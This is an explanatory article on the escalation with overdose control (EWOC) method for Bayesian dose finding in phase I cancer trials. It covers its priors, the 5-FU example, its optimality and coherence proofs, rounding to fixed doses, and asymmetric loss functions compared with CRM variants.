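# Escalation with overdose control and asymmetric loss in dose finding

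## Why first trials of a cancer drug need a rule for the next dose

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) is a statistical rule for choosing doses in the first trials of a drug in people. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed it for cancer drugs in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*. Each new patient receives the highest dose whose probability of being too high stays within a limit the investigators set. The rule is Bayesian, meaning that the investigators express their knowledge of the right dose as probabilities and revise them as results come in.

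Phase I trials are the first tests of a new drug, or a new combination of drugs, in humans. Their main purpose is to find a dose for the phase II and phase III trials that later measure whether the drug works. For most medicines, the participants are healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are usually too toxic for that, as Saxena, Rubens and colleagues explain in *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* (2022), so investigators recruit cancer patients who have not responded to standard treatments. Such patients are rare and the trials are small. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (2024), Li, Zhou and Yan reviewed 256 trials published between 2020 and 2022, and only a little over half had 20 or more patients. Patients typically enter one at a time or in small groups, and the results from earlier patients guide the next dose.

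Those results cover side effects, not whether the drug works. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* that this is because investigators choose the next dose after one cycle of treatment, usually three to six weeks, while tumour shrinkage or longer survival takes months or years to show.

A dose that is too high can kill. In a trial of the drug AFM11, a patient in the sixth group, patient 17, died of a toxic reaction. That group's weekly dose began at 130 nanograms per kilogram of body weight and rose to 400. *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial* (2020) works out what the results from the first five groups implied for the sixth, and argues that a more realistic model of the drug's toxicity might have led to a safer trial. Such deaths are uncommon. Naoko Takebe and colleagues surveyed two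 decades of solid-tumour trials and put the risk of death from the tested treatment at less than 1%, according to the National Cancer Institute's *phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants*.

A dose that is too low also does harm, though less visibly, because it takes up one of the few chances these patients have left. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 460 phase I cancer trials from 1991 to 2002, in which 10.6% of the patients assessed for a response had one. That rate is modest, but high enough for a patient to enter a trial hoping to be treated as well as to help research. With classic cell-killing drugs, doctors expect no benefit from a dose that causes no side effects. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) reports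 that traditional trial designs err more often towards doses that are too low than towards doses that are too high.

### The dose that a trial looks for

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against a higher dose. Each trial's protocol defines which side effects qualify before the first patient enters, usually using a standard scale from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death). In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777 in Philadelphia, for example, a DLT was either a grade 4 side effect in the blood or a grade 3 side effect elsewhere, other than hair loss, nausea or vomiting. It had to appear by the third week of the first cycle and be at least possibly related to the drug.

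Some DLTs are the price of an effective dose, and investigators decide beforehand how many they will accept. The target toxicity rate, θ, is the share of patients for whom they judge a DLT acceptable. Common values are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33. According to Tighiouart and Rogatko, θ is relatively high when the DLT is reversible or non-fatal and low when it threatens life. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which statisticians write as γ, is the dose that produces DLTs at exactly this rate:

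P(DLT | dose = γ) = θ

The vertical bar means "given that". An overdose is any dose above the true MTD, whether or not it harms the patient who receives it. EWOC uses the definition of MTD in the formula, but doctors also use the term more loosely. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, note that in American trials MTD has meant the highest dose level at which no more than 33% of patients have a DLT, while in European and Japanese trials it has meant the lowest level at which at least 33% do.

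Nearly all of these designs assume that toxicity rises with dose. Wheeler writes in *Overview of phase I designs* that, under this assumption, a patient who has a DLT at some dose would also have had one at any higher dose. Each patient then has a threshold, and the probability of a DLT at a given dose is the share of patients whose thresholds lie at or below that dose. Without this assumption, investigators could not use a safe result at one dose to judge lower doses, or a toxic result to judge higher ones.

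The MTD describes a population, so some patients will have a DLT well below it. O'Quigley and Conaway note that children with acute leukaemia tolerate higher doses for their weight than adults do, while patients weakened by earlier treatment tolerate less. A single MTD for such a mixture can be too toxic for one group and too weak for another. The assumption that benefit also rises with dose is less secure for newer drugs that target particular molecules in cancer cells, since these may work at doses that cause little toxicity. Even so, 97.7% of the trials in the review by Li and colleagues still set out to find an MTD.

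### Prior, posterior and quantile

Nobody knows the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) when a trial begins. A Bayesian design starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the MTD before any patient has taken the drug. Updating these probabilities with data from the trial gives the posterior distribution.

In an invented example, a drug's MTD must be 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 mg, and θ = 0.30. The investigators think all five values are equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.20. They treat three patients at 200 mg, and none has a DLT. If the MTD is 200 mg, the chance of a DLT at that dose is 0.30 by definition. The chance is greater if the MTD is lower and smaller if it is higher, and the investigators use the toxicity model to calculate it. To apply Bayes' theorem, they multiply each prior probability by the chance of seeing no DLTs in three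 patients if that MTD is correct, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

| Possible MTD | Prior | Chance of a DLT at 200 mg | Chance of no DLT in three patients | Posterior | Running total of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 200 mg | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 300 mg | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 400 mg | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.831 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
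| 500 mg | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.885 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A quantile is the value at which the running total first reaches a given level. The 0.50-quantile, or median, of this posterior distribution is 400 mg, and the 0.25-quantile is 300 mg. They were 300 mg and 200 mg before the three patients' good results, which moved each up by one step.

The table also gives the probability that the next dose would be an overdose. A dose of 400 mg is too high if the MTD is 100, 200 or 300 mg, which has a probability of 0.41. For 300 mg, the probability of overdose is 0.16. The feasibility bound, α, is the highest probability of overdose that the investigators accept. With α = 0.25, they could give the fourth patient 300 mg but not 400 mg.

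α and θ are easy to confuse because both are probabilities related to toxicity and their usual values are close. Rogatko and colleagues, for example, ran their simulations with θ = 0.33 and α = 0.25. The target rate θ is the acceptable probability of a DLT at the right dose, while α is the highest acceptable probability that the next dose is above the right one. If investigators knew for certain that the MTD of the invented drug was 300 mg, the probability that 300 mg was an overdose would be zero, but 30% of the patients who took it would still have a DLT. An overdose also doesn't always cause a DLT, so α = 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of patients will be harmed. If the true MTD were 100 mg, a patient given 200 mg would have received an overdose but would still have a 50% chance of avoiding a DLT.

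The choice of θ depends on the severity of the expected side effects. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues explain in *FDA and Innovative Designs* that α instead reflects the clinician's level of concern about overdosing.

### Two earlier ways of choosing the next dose

Most trials use no probabilities of this kind. Under the 3+3 rule, which cancer researchers first used in 1971, the investigators fix a series of increasing doses and treat three patients at the lowest. If none has a DLT, the next three receive the next dose up. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of these has a DLT. If two or more patients at a level have a DLT, escalation stops and the level below becomes the recommended dose. The rule is simple and cautious, and Li and colleagues found it in about 74% of recent trials. Le Tourneau and colleagues list its drawbacks: many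 steps, many patients on doses that are probably too weak, and decisions that ignore results from other levels. The rule also has no setting for θ. Saxena and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the rule moves past a dose with a true DLT probability p, which is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵. This is 49% for a dose at which 30% of patients have a DLT, and 17% for one at which half of them do.

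In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the method of that name (CRM), which treats each patient at the current best estimate of the MTD. The investigators choose a simple curve that links dose to the probability of a DLT, update it with all the results so far, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated probability is closest to θ. In an example from O'Quigley and Conaway with six dose levels and θ = 0.20, the estimates for the three lowest levels after nine patients were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.32, so the tenth patient received the second level. The method uses all the data and treats few patients at doses far from the target.

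### The case for overdose control

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher wanted the CRM to give every participant the dose that the evidence so far favoured, so that the search for a dose would not sacrifice present patients to future ones. But the CRM favours the dose whose estimated DLT risk is closest to the target, so it treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*, give an example with two doses and a target of 0.30. Ten patients have taken each dose, with two DLTs at the lower and four at the higher. The estimated risks, 0.20 and 0.40, are equally far from the target, so the criterion ranks the doses equally, although few doctors would consider them equally good choices.

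It also does not account for how uncertain the estimate is. If the best estimate is the median of a smooth posterior distribution, a patient given that dose has a 50% chance of an overdose, both early in the trial, when the true MTD may be far lower, and late, when any error is likely to be small. Clinicians were wary of the CRM, and Le Tourneau and colleagues report that its original form gained little acceptance because a wrong model could expose patients to highly toxic doses. Statisticians responded with safeguards, such as starting at the lowest dose and moving up one level at a time. These slow the escalation but do not quantify the next patient's risk of an overdose.

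Babb and colleagues designed their method, EWOC, around that chance, citing "the ethical need to control the probability of overdosing". EWOC approaches the MTD as fast as it can while keeping the predicted proportion of patients who receive an overdose at or below a chosen value. Giving the highest dose this limit allows also addresses the other worry, about doses too weak to help. O'Quigley and Conaway, among others, later described EWOC as minimising the probability of an overdose, which taken literally would keep every patient on the lowest dose available. In the original paper's simulations, EWOC gave overdoses to a smaller proportion of patients than a variant of the CRM did, with fewer toxicities and comparable accuracy in estimating the MTD.

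How far this departs from the CRM is disputed. O'Quigley and Conaway see no fundamental difference apart from the measure of distance, and point out that a CRM trial could get a similar effect by counting distances above the target as larger than distances below it. They still think the change of emphasis is useful, because it makes statisticians and clinicians discuss openly what they want for the patients in the trial. They add that underdosing might be the greater concern in some trials.

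## How the overdose bound chooses the next dose

To apply the bound α, investigators need a posterior distribution of the MTD that they can update after every patient. In EWOC, they compute it using a curve that links the dose to the probability of a DLT. Before the trial, they choose the form of this curve, the lowest and highest doses, the prior distributions, and the values of θ and α. The patients' results then determine each dose.

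### From a curve to a dose

Babb and colleagues used the logistic curve, an S-shaped function whose values always lie between 0 and 1:

P(DLT | dose = x) = exp(β₀ + β₁x) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁x))

Here β₁ is positive and sets how steeply toxicity rises with dose, while β₀ shifts the curve left or right. These numbers mean little to a doctor, so Babb and colleagues rewrote the curve in terms of the MTD, γ, and the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose x_min, ρ₀.

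The rewriting is easiest to follow on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and on this scale the logistic curve becomes the straight line β₀ + β₁x. Two points fix a straight line. The curve has height ρ₀ at x_min and, by the definition of the MTD, height θ at γ, so

logit P(DLT | dose = x) = logit ρ₀ + (logit θ − logit ρ₀) × (x − x_min) / (γ − x_min)

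Each pair of values for γ and ρ₀ gives one complete dose-toxicity curve. For example, if the lowest dose is 140, θ = 1/3, γ = 300 and ρ₀ = 0.08, the probability of a DLT is 16% at a dose of 211, 33% at 300 and 43% at 336.

Doctors often have evidence from preliminary studies at or near the starting dose, and they can express this evidence as a prior for ρ₀. If they were sure of ρ₀, they could fix it and leave γ as the only unknown. Tighiouart and Rogatko report that none of the clinical researchers they worked with in more than ten years of designing EWOC trials chose to do this, and that these researchers were usually very uncertain about toxicity at the first dose.

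The original design uses independent uniform priors for γ and ρ₀. The prior for γ runs from x_min to the highest dose, x_max, and the prior for ρ₀ runs from 0 to θ. (A ρ₀ above θ would put the MTD below the lowest dose.) Tighiouart and Rogatko have doubts about the upper limit on γ and about the independence of the priors. If the true MTD lies above x_max, the trial will generally never reach it, and the limit slows escalation even when no patient has a DLT. Independence is also hard to believe, because a starting dose nearly as toxic as the target suggests that the MTD is close by. With Babb, they later developed priors that have no upper limit on γ and that link a high ρ₀ to a low γ. Trials with such a prior were safer and estimated the MTD about as well.

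After n patients, the investigators compute the likelihood of each pair (γ, ρ₀), which is the probability of the observed results if that pair is correct. Let p(x) be the probability of a DLT at dose x on the pair's curve. A patient who had a DLT at dose x contributes a factor p(x), and a patient who had none contributes 1 − p(x). The likelihood is the product of these factors. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior to give the joint posterior distribution of γ and ρ₀. Integrating over ρ₀ then leaves the posterior distribution of γ alone, whose running total is the distribution function Πₙ:

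Πₙ(x) = P(γ ≤ x | results of the first n patients)

On a continuous scale, the chance that γ equals x exactly is zero, so Πₙ(x) is simply the probability that dose x is an overdose. EWOC sets this probability to α and solves for the dose:

xₙ₊₁ = Πₙ⁻¹(α)

The next patient receives the α-quantile of the posterior distribution, which is the highest dose that meets the overdose bound. This quantile also minimises an expected loss that weights overdoses more heavily than underdoses. A computer does the integration using whatever results are available when a new patient arrives, so investigators do not have to wait for every earlier patient's outcome.

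### The 5-fluorouracil trial

Babb and colleagues illustrated the method with a trial of 5-fluorouracil (5-FU), a chemotherapy drug, in patients with solid tumours who also took fixed doses of leucovorin and topotecan. *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (Bartroff and Lai, 2010) explains the dose range. Preliminary studies suggested that 140 mg/m² (milligrams per square metre of body surface) was safe alongside topotecan, and a previous trial had put the MTD of 5-FU without topotecan at 425 mg/m². Because the combination was more toxic than 5-FU alone, 425 mg/m² was the maximum dose. A DLT was a grade 4 side effect in the blood, or a grade 3 or 4 side effect elsewhere, within two weeks. The target rate θ was 1/3 and the feasibility bound α was 0.25.

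The first patient receives 140 mg/m². Suppose this patient has no DLT. The probability of that result is 1 − ρ₀ whatever the value of γ, because ρ₀ is by definition the probability of a DLT at 140. The result makes low values of ρ₀ more plausible, but it does not favour any value of γ over another. As the priors are independent, the posterior distribution of γ is still uniform from 140 to 425. Its 0.25-quantile lies a quarter of the way along this range:

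x₂ = 140 + 0.25 × (425 − 140) = 140 + 0.25 × 285 = 211.25

The second patient therefore receives 211 mg/m². The prior for ρ₀ runs from 0 to 0.2 in Bartroff and Lai's account and from 0 to 1/3 in other versions of the example, but both give the same dose.

If the first patient does have a DLT, the likelihood is ρ₀, which again does not depend on γ. The posterior distribution of γ would still be uniform, so the formula would raise the dose to 211 straight after a toxic reaction at the lowest dose. EWOC therefore needs a separate instruction for this case. Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend stopping the trial, while Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, also mentions suspending it to reconsider the dose range.

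Even when the first patient does well, clinicians may find the second dose too high so early in a trial, as Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) note in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*. The second dose depends only on the range and α. In the 5-FU trial, it is 51% above the first dose. In the R115777 trial in Philadelphia, where the range was 60 to 600 mg/m² and α started at 0.30, the formula gives a second dose of 222 mg/m², almost four times the first.

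From the second patient onwards, the results change the distribution of γ. Wheeler simulated a 5-FU trial with 40 patients, a true MTD of 300 mg/m² and a true ρ₀ of 0.08. The second patient received 211 and had no DLT. Averaged over the plausible values of ρ₀, the chance of no DLT at that dose is about 20% if the MTD is 160, 67% if it is 211 and 80% if it is 350. The result therefore makes low MTDs less likely, and the probability that 211 is an overdose drops from one in four to about one in seven. The third patient receives 243, the dose that now has a 25% probability of being an overdose. If the second patient had had a DLT, the third dose would have been roughly 165.

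The table gives all 40 doses in Wheeler's simulated trial, in mg/m². Bold type marks the patients who had a DLT.

| Patients | Doses in order | DLTs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 140, 211, 243, 261, 276, 290, 300, 311, 319, 328 | 0 |
| 11–20 | **336**, 320, **328**, **311**, 297, 303, **310**, **297**, 285, **290** | 6 |
| 21–30 | **279**, **268**, 258, **260**, 252, **257**, **246**, 238, 243, **245** | 6 |
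| 31–40 | **237**, **229**, 223, **225**, 219, 222, **224**, **217**, 212, 214 | 5 |

The first three increases are 71, 32 and 18 mg/m². By the tenth patient they have shrunk to about 8, because each new result changes the distribution less as data accumulate. The first DLT occurs at 336 and brings the dose back to 320. After that, the dose mostly falls more after a DLT than it rises after a patient without one. For example, it rises by 7 after patient 16 and falls by 13 after patient 17. Most patients should have no DLT at these doses, so a DLT is more surprising and more informative.

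Nine of the 40 doses exceed the true MTD of 300, all between the eighth and the seventeenth patient. The last dose, 214, is well below the MTD, with a true DLT probability of 16%, about half the target. Much of this shortfall is due to chance. On the true curve, these 40 doses would cause about ten DLTs on average, but the simulated patients had 17, which made the drug look more toxic than it was. The rule also chooses low doses by design, since the 0.25-quantile stays below the median until the posterior distribution has become very narrow.

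This makes it difficult to name an MTD at the end of the trial. Babb and colleagues suggested using the posterior mean. In practice, clinicians often name the dose that the next patient would have received. Wheeler and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten true curves in the 5-FU setting. They found that with α fixed at 0.25, the posterior median tended to overestimate the MTD and the next recommended dose tended to underestimate it. They advise against using the median with a fixed α because it was poor at identifying the right dose.

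### The least underdosing the bound allows

Zacks, Rogatko and Babb (1998), in *Optimal Bayesian-feasible dose escalation for cancer phase I trials*, proved that EWOC is optimal among feasible dose sequences. In Tighiouart and Rogatko's account of the result, a sequence is feasible if, from the second patient on, each dose has a posterior probability of at most α of being an overdose. A patient's shortfall is γ − x if the dose x is below the MTD, γ, and zero otherwise. EWOC has the smallest expected total shortfall of any feasible sequence, however many patients the trial treats.

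The proof works through one patient at a time. Given the results so far, the feasible doses are the α-quantile and everything below it. Whatever the true MTD is, a higher dose within this set never increases the shortfall, so the best choice is the α-quantile itself. Averaging over all possible results from earlier patients extends this conclusion to the whole trial.

This argument takes the data available for each patient as given and does not account for the information each dose produces, which could help treat later patients better. Bartroff and Lai call EWOC and the CRM "myopic" for this reason. They compared EWOC with a design that simulates the rest of the trial before choosing each dose, using the 5-FU setting with 24 patients. Looking ahead reduced their overall measure, which combined the dosing errors for all patients with the error in the final estimate of the MTD, by nearly 30%.

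The improvement is consistent with the theorem because the look-ahead design is not restricted to feasible doses. It gave overdoses to 29% of patients, compared with 20% under EWOC and 63% under the CRM. It also took 49 minutes to simulate one trial on a desktop computer, while EWOC took 0.12 seconds.

### Convergence to the MTD

A dose-finding rule is consistent if its doses converge to the true MTD as the number of patients grows. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, points out that consistency also matters ethically, because in a trial with fixed dose levels it means that every patient after a certain point receives the right dose.

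Zacks and colleagues proved consistency for a version of EWOC with one unknown. The investigators know a dose that never causes a DLT and a higher dose at which the probability of a DLT has a known, high value, but they don't know how steep the curve is between these doses. Zacks and colleagues assumed that the true steepness lies within a known interval and that the prior is uniform over that interval. They also assumed that the curve is smooth, and that it never becomes flat or comes too close to 0 or 1 within the range of doses the trial may use.

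The conditions on the curve ensure that every patient's result is informative. If a DLT were certain or impossible at some dose, the outcome there would give no information. If the curve were flat over a range of doses, those doses would all carry the same risk, and no number of patients could show which was the MTD. As informative results accumulate, the posterior distribution concentrates around the true MTD. All its quantiles converge to that value, so a rule that uses the 0.25-quantile ends up at the same dose as one that uses the median.

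The theorem assumes unlimited patients and a true curve of the assumed form. Real trials stop after a few dozen patients, and Wheeler's simulated trial was still 86 mg/m² below the MTD at its fortieth patient. According to Cheung, consistency is hard to achieve without strong assumptions about the curve when a trial has only a few fixed doses and ethical limits on moving between them.

Dropping the curve does not help, as one of Cheung's examples shows. A trial with a target rate of 20% treats patients in pairs. It estimates the toxicity of each dose from the results at that dose, assuming only that toxicity does not fall as the dose rises. The first pair has no DLT at level 1, and one of the next two patients has a DLT at level 2. The estimate for level 2 is now 50%, so the trial returns to level 1. It stays there however many patients tolerate that dose, because good results at level 1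 cannot lower the estimate for level 2. If level 2 is the MTD, the trial has at least a 36% chance of getting stuck this way. In EWOC the curve connects the doses, so a run of patients without DLTs at a low dose also lowers the estimated risk at higher doses, and the trial can escalate again.

### Coherence

In 2005, Cheung introduced coherence, the ethical requirement that the dose never rise right after a patient has a DLT and never fall right after a patient does not. A design that seeks only the most informative dose for each patient may well violate this requirement. Cheung extends it to groups of patients: the dose should not rise if the share of the group that had a DLT is at or above the target rate, and should not fall if that share is at or below the target.

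With a fixed α, EWOC is coherent from the second patient on. Tighiouart and Rogatko proved this for a curve with one unknown by showing that a DLT increases Πₙ at every dose. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, gave a more general proof that covers the two-parameter curve. For EWOC, the proof reduces to a comparison at a single dose.

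Suppose that patient n has just received the dose xₙ, which EWOC chose so that the probability of an overdose was exactly α. Because toxicity rises with dose, the probability of a DLT at xₙ is above θ on curves whose MTD is below xₙ, and below θ on curves whose MTD is above xₙ. A DLT is therefore more likely under any curve that makes xₙ an overdose than under any curve that does not. If one occurs, Bayes' theorem shifts probability towards the curves that make xₙ an overdose, and the probability that xₙ was an overdose rises above α. The next dose must then be lower for its own probability of overdose to equal α. If the patient has no DLT, the same reasoning leads to a higher dose.

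In Wheeler's table, all 38 moves after the second patient fit this pattern. The proof does not cover the move after the first patient, who receives the lowest dose by convention and not because it is the α-quantile, so a DLT in this patient needs a separate instruction. The proof also requires α to be the same for both patients, because an increase in α between them can outweigh the effect of a DLT.

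### Rounding to fixed doses

Many trials cannot give a patient 243 mg/m² because the investigators have fixed a short list of doses in advance. In these trials, EWOC calculates the continuous dose as before, then rounds it to a dose on the list. Diniz, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2017), in *Comparison Between Continuous and Discrete Doses Using Escalation With Overdose Control*, describe two ways to do this, rounding down, which prioritizes safety, and rounding to the nearest dose, which lets the trial explore more of the list.

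Suppose that only multiples of 50 mg/m² were available for the third patient in Wheeler's trial. Rounding down from 243 would give 200, which at that point has only about a 10% probability of being an overdose, well below the bound. Rounding to the nearest dose would give 250, which has a probability of about 28%, slightly above the bound. Of the two methods, only rounding down guarantees that the overdose probability is at most α. The software that *GUIP1* describes has the same effect, since it selects a dose level whose probability of exceeding the MTD is at most α.

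Tighiouart and Rogatko's version lies between these two. The investigators set two tolerances, T₁ and T₂. The next patient receives the highest available dose that is no more than T₁ above the continuous recommendation and whose probability of overdose is no more than T₂ above α. If both tolerances are zero, the rule rounds down. With T₁ = 10 mg/m² and T₂ = 0.05, the patient in the example would receive 250 mg/m², which is 7 mg/m² above the recommendation and has a probability of overdose about 0.03 above α. An advantage of this version is that the investigators decide before the trial how far above α rounding may raise the probability of overdose.

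Diniz and colleagues used simulations to find out what a trial loses by using fixed doses. They scaled the dose range to run from 0 to 1 and compared continuous dosing with four evenly spaced grids of 21, 11, 6 and 5 doses. The true MTD was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The true dose-toxicity curve took four shapes, some of which did not match the logistic curve the design assumed. Each trial had 20, 40 or 60 patients. Trials that used a grid rounded each recommended dose to the nearest one on the grid and could not skip a level. In every trial, α started at 0.05 and rose over time, so the results do not apply directly to a fixed α of 0.25.

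The average error in the estimated MTD, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, was about the same for all the grids, but the squared error grew as the number of doses fell. Patients on fixed doses had no more DLTs on average than patients on continuous doses, and sometimes fewer. But with fewer doses, more trials ended with an overall DLT rate over ten percentage points from the target, which suggests that these trials could not get close enough to the right dose.

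Performance depended most on whether the grid included the MTD. The five-dose grid, which has no dose within 15% of the MTD when the MTD is 0.2 or 0.6, did much worse than the rest. With the six-dose grid, the estimate fell close to the MTD more often than with continuous dosing, and more patients received a dose close to it. This was largely because the six doses (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) included every MTD in the study. Investigators in a real trial usually choose five or six doses arbitrarily and cannot know whether one of them is the MTD, so Diniz and colleagues favour continuous doses when little is known about the MTD. Many cancer drugs are given intravenously, which makes intermediate doses easier to give than with tablets, but clinicians are used to moving up and down a fixed list of doses.

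## How unequal costs of too much and too little set the dose

The feasibility bound α limits the probability of an overdose and also determines how much more heavily an overdose is weighted than an underdose. If the loss from a wrong dose grows in proportion to its distance from the MTD, and grows faster above the MTD than below it, the dose with the lowest expected loss is a quantile of the MTD's posterior distribution. Investigators who set α at 0.25 in effect treat each milligram above the MTD as three times as bad as each milligram below it.

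### The loss function behind EWOC

A loss function states the cost of giving dose x when the true MTD is γ. Bartroff and Lai write EWOC's loss in two parts:

loss = α(γ − x) for an underdose (x ≤ γ)

loss = (1 − α)(x − γ) for an overdose (x ≥ γ)

With α = 0.25, a dose 100 mg below the MTD costs 25 and a dose 100 mg above it costs 75. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every loss by the same number does not change which dose is best. Only the cost ratio K matters, which is the cost of an overdose divided by the cost of an equally large underdose:

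K = (1 − α)/α, so α = 1/(1 + K)

A ratio of 1 gives α = 0.50, the median. A ratio of 3 gives 0.25, a ratio of 19 gives 0.05 and a ratio of 99 gives 0.01. The statistician can therefore choose α by asking the doctors how many milligrams of underdosing they would accept to avoid one milligram of overdosing.

Since nobody knows γ, the investigators average the loss over the posterior distribution. Writing E for this average, and a raised plus sign for a quantity that counts as zero when it is negative, the expected loss of dose x is

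L(x) = α E[(γ − x)⁺] + (1 − α) E[(x − γ)⁺]

Now raise the dose by a very small amount. If the MTD is above x, the underdose shrinks and the loss falls at the rate α. If the MTD is below x, the overdose grows and the loss rises at the rate 1 − α. The probability that the MTD is below x is Πₙ(x), so the slope of the expected loss is

L′(x) = −α(1 − Πₙ(x)) + (1 − α)Πₙ(x) = Πₙ(x) − α

The expected loss falls as the dose increases while the probability of an overdose is below α, and rises once that probability is above α. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the EWOC dose, where Πₙ(x) = α.

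The same result holds for a short list of doses. Suppose a drug's MTD is 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 mg, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and α = 0.25. The table gives the average underdose and overdose at each dose, the EWOC loss, and the average squared error for comparison.

| Dose (mg) | Probability that this is the MTD | Average underdose (mg) | Average overdose (mg) | Expected EWOC loss | Expected squared error |
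|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 52,000 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 110 | 10 | 35 | 22,000 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 10 | 110 | 85 | 22,000 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 150 | 52,000 |

EWOC's loss is lowest at 200 mg. Going up to 300 mg would cut the average underdose by 70 mg, lowering the loss by 17.5, but it would add 30 mg to the average overdose, raising the loss by 22.5. Squared error, which treats overdoses and underdoses alike, is lowest at 300 mg, the mean of the distribution. The version of the CRM that Bartroff and Lai study also gives 300 mg, because each patient receives the posterior mean of the MTD.

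The best dose is 200 mg for any cost ratio K between about 2.3 and 9. Below that range it is 300 mg, and above it 100 mg. A team unsure whether an overdose is three or six times as bad as an underdose would therefore give this patient 200 mg either way. With a continuous range of doses, every change in K would move the best dose a little.

### Asymmetric rules within other designs

EWOC measures errors in units of dose, whereas the CRM compares estimated DLT probabilities with the target θ. O'Quigley and Conaway suggested counting distances above the target as larger than distances below it, which would give the CRM an asymmetric loss. In Mozgunov and Jaki's example, two doses with estimated risks of 0.20 and 0.40 are equally far from a target of 0.30, and tripling distances above the target would favour the lower dose. However, this weighted distance depends only on the estimates and not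 on their uncertainty, so the same estimates give the same answer after four patients as after forty. EWOC's quantile, by contrast, moves towards the median as the posterior distribution narrows.

Mozgunov and Jaki tried to deal with both asymmetry and uncertainty in one formula. For a dose with DLT probability p, their criterion is

δ = (p − θ)² / (pᵃ(1 − p)²⁻ᵃ)

and the next patients receive the dose with the smallest average δ over the posterior distribution. The numerator is the ordinary squared distance. The denominator approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the criterion becomes very large for doses that are almost certainly harmless or almost certainly toxic. The number a, between 0 and 2, sets the balance between the two sides. With a = 1 the denominator is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the criterion favours the higher of the two doses in the example, with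 0.042 against 0.063. With a = 0.5 it favours the lower dose, with 0.031 against 0.034. A value near 2θ makes roughly the same choices as squared distance, and smaller values are more cautious.

Mozgunov and Jaki first tested the criterion by changing only the allocation rule of a CRM, so the comparison with the ordinary CRM isolates the effect of the asymmetry. They simulated 40,000 trials for each of six true dose-toxicity curves, with six doses, 30 patients per trial and a target of 0.25. With a = 0.3, the share of patients who had a DLT fell by two to three percentage points on every curve, or nearly one patient per trial. The trials did not become worse at finding the MTD. When the lowest dose was the MTD, they identified it 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the ordinary CRM, and the difference was small on most of the other curves.

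Their comparison with EWOC is harder to interpret. They used ten curves, 40 patients and a target of 0.33, and scored each design on an index that equals 1 if every trial selects the exact MTD. The most cautious version of the new rule, with a = 0.10, averaged 0.83. EWOC with α fixed at 0.25 scored about 0.15 lower, with a similar number of DLTs. But the new rule used a curve with one unknown parameter and EWOC used the logistic curve with two, so the choice of curve may explain as much of the gap as the choice of loss.

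Mozgunov and Jaki also reran a real trial of everolimus, given with two other drugs to patients with metastatic breast cancer. The trial had three regimens (5 mg daily, 10 mg daily and 30 mg weekly), and 16 of its 33 patients had a DLT. They put the results in a random order within each regimen, except that they chose a first group of three patients without DLTs. Both rules then moved to the second regimen, where one of three patients had a DLT. The ordinary CRM stayed there at first, then went up to the third regimen, where all three patients had a DLT, and then moved back down. A clinician would have stopped the trial as too toxic after 21 patients, 10 of whom had a DLT. The new rule went from the second regimen back to the first, where all three patients had a DLT, and led to the same conclusion after 9 patients, 4 of whom had a DLT.

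This example uses one ordering of the results, with a favourable start. When the first group had one, two or three DLTs, both rules stayed at the lowest regimen throughout. The example shows how a cautious criterion can avoid a harmful escalation, but not how often it would do so.

Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, start from the aim of learning. Their design sorts the available doses into those with a DLT probability at or below θ and those above it. Let p(d) be the posterior probability that dose d belongs to the acceptable set, so that 1 − p(d) is the probability that it is an overdose. The probability of sorting the dose wrongly is the smaller of these two numbers. A design interested only in learning would test the dose for which this probability is highest, but it would not distinguish between a dose with p(d) = 0.6 and its more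 toxic neighbour with p(d) = 0.4. Seno and colleagues therefore multiply by a weight that shrinks as the risk of an overdose grows:

score(d) = p(d)ʳ × min(p(d), 1 − p(d))

With r = 1, the two doses score 0.24 and 0.16, and the next patients receive the safer one.

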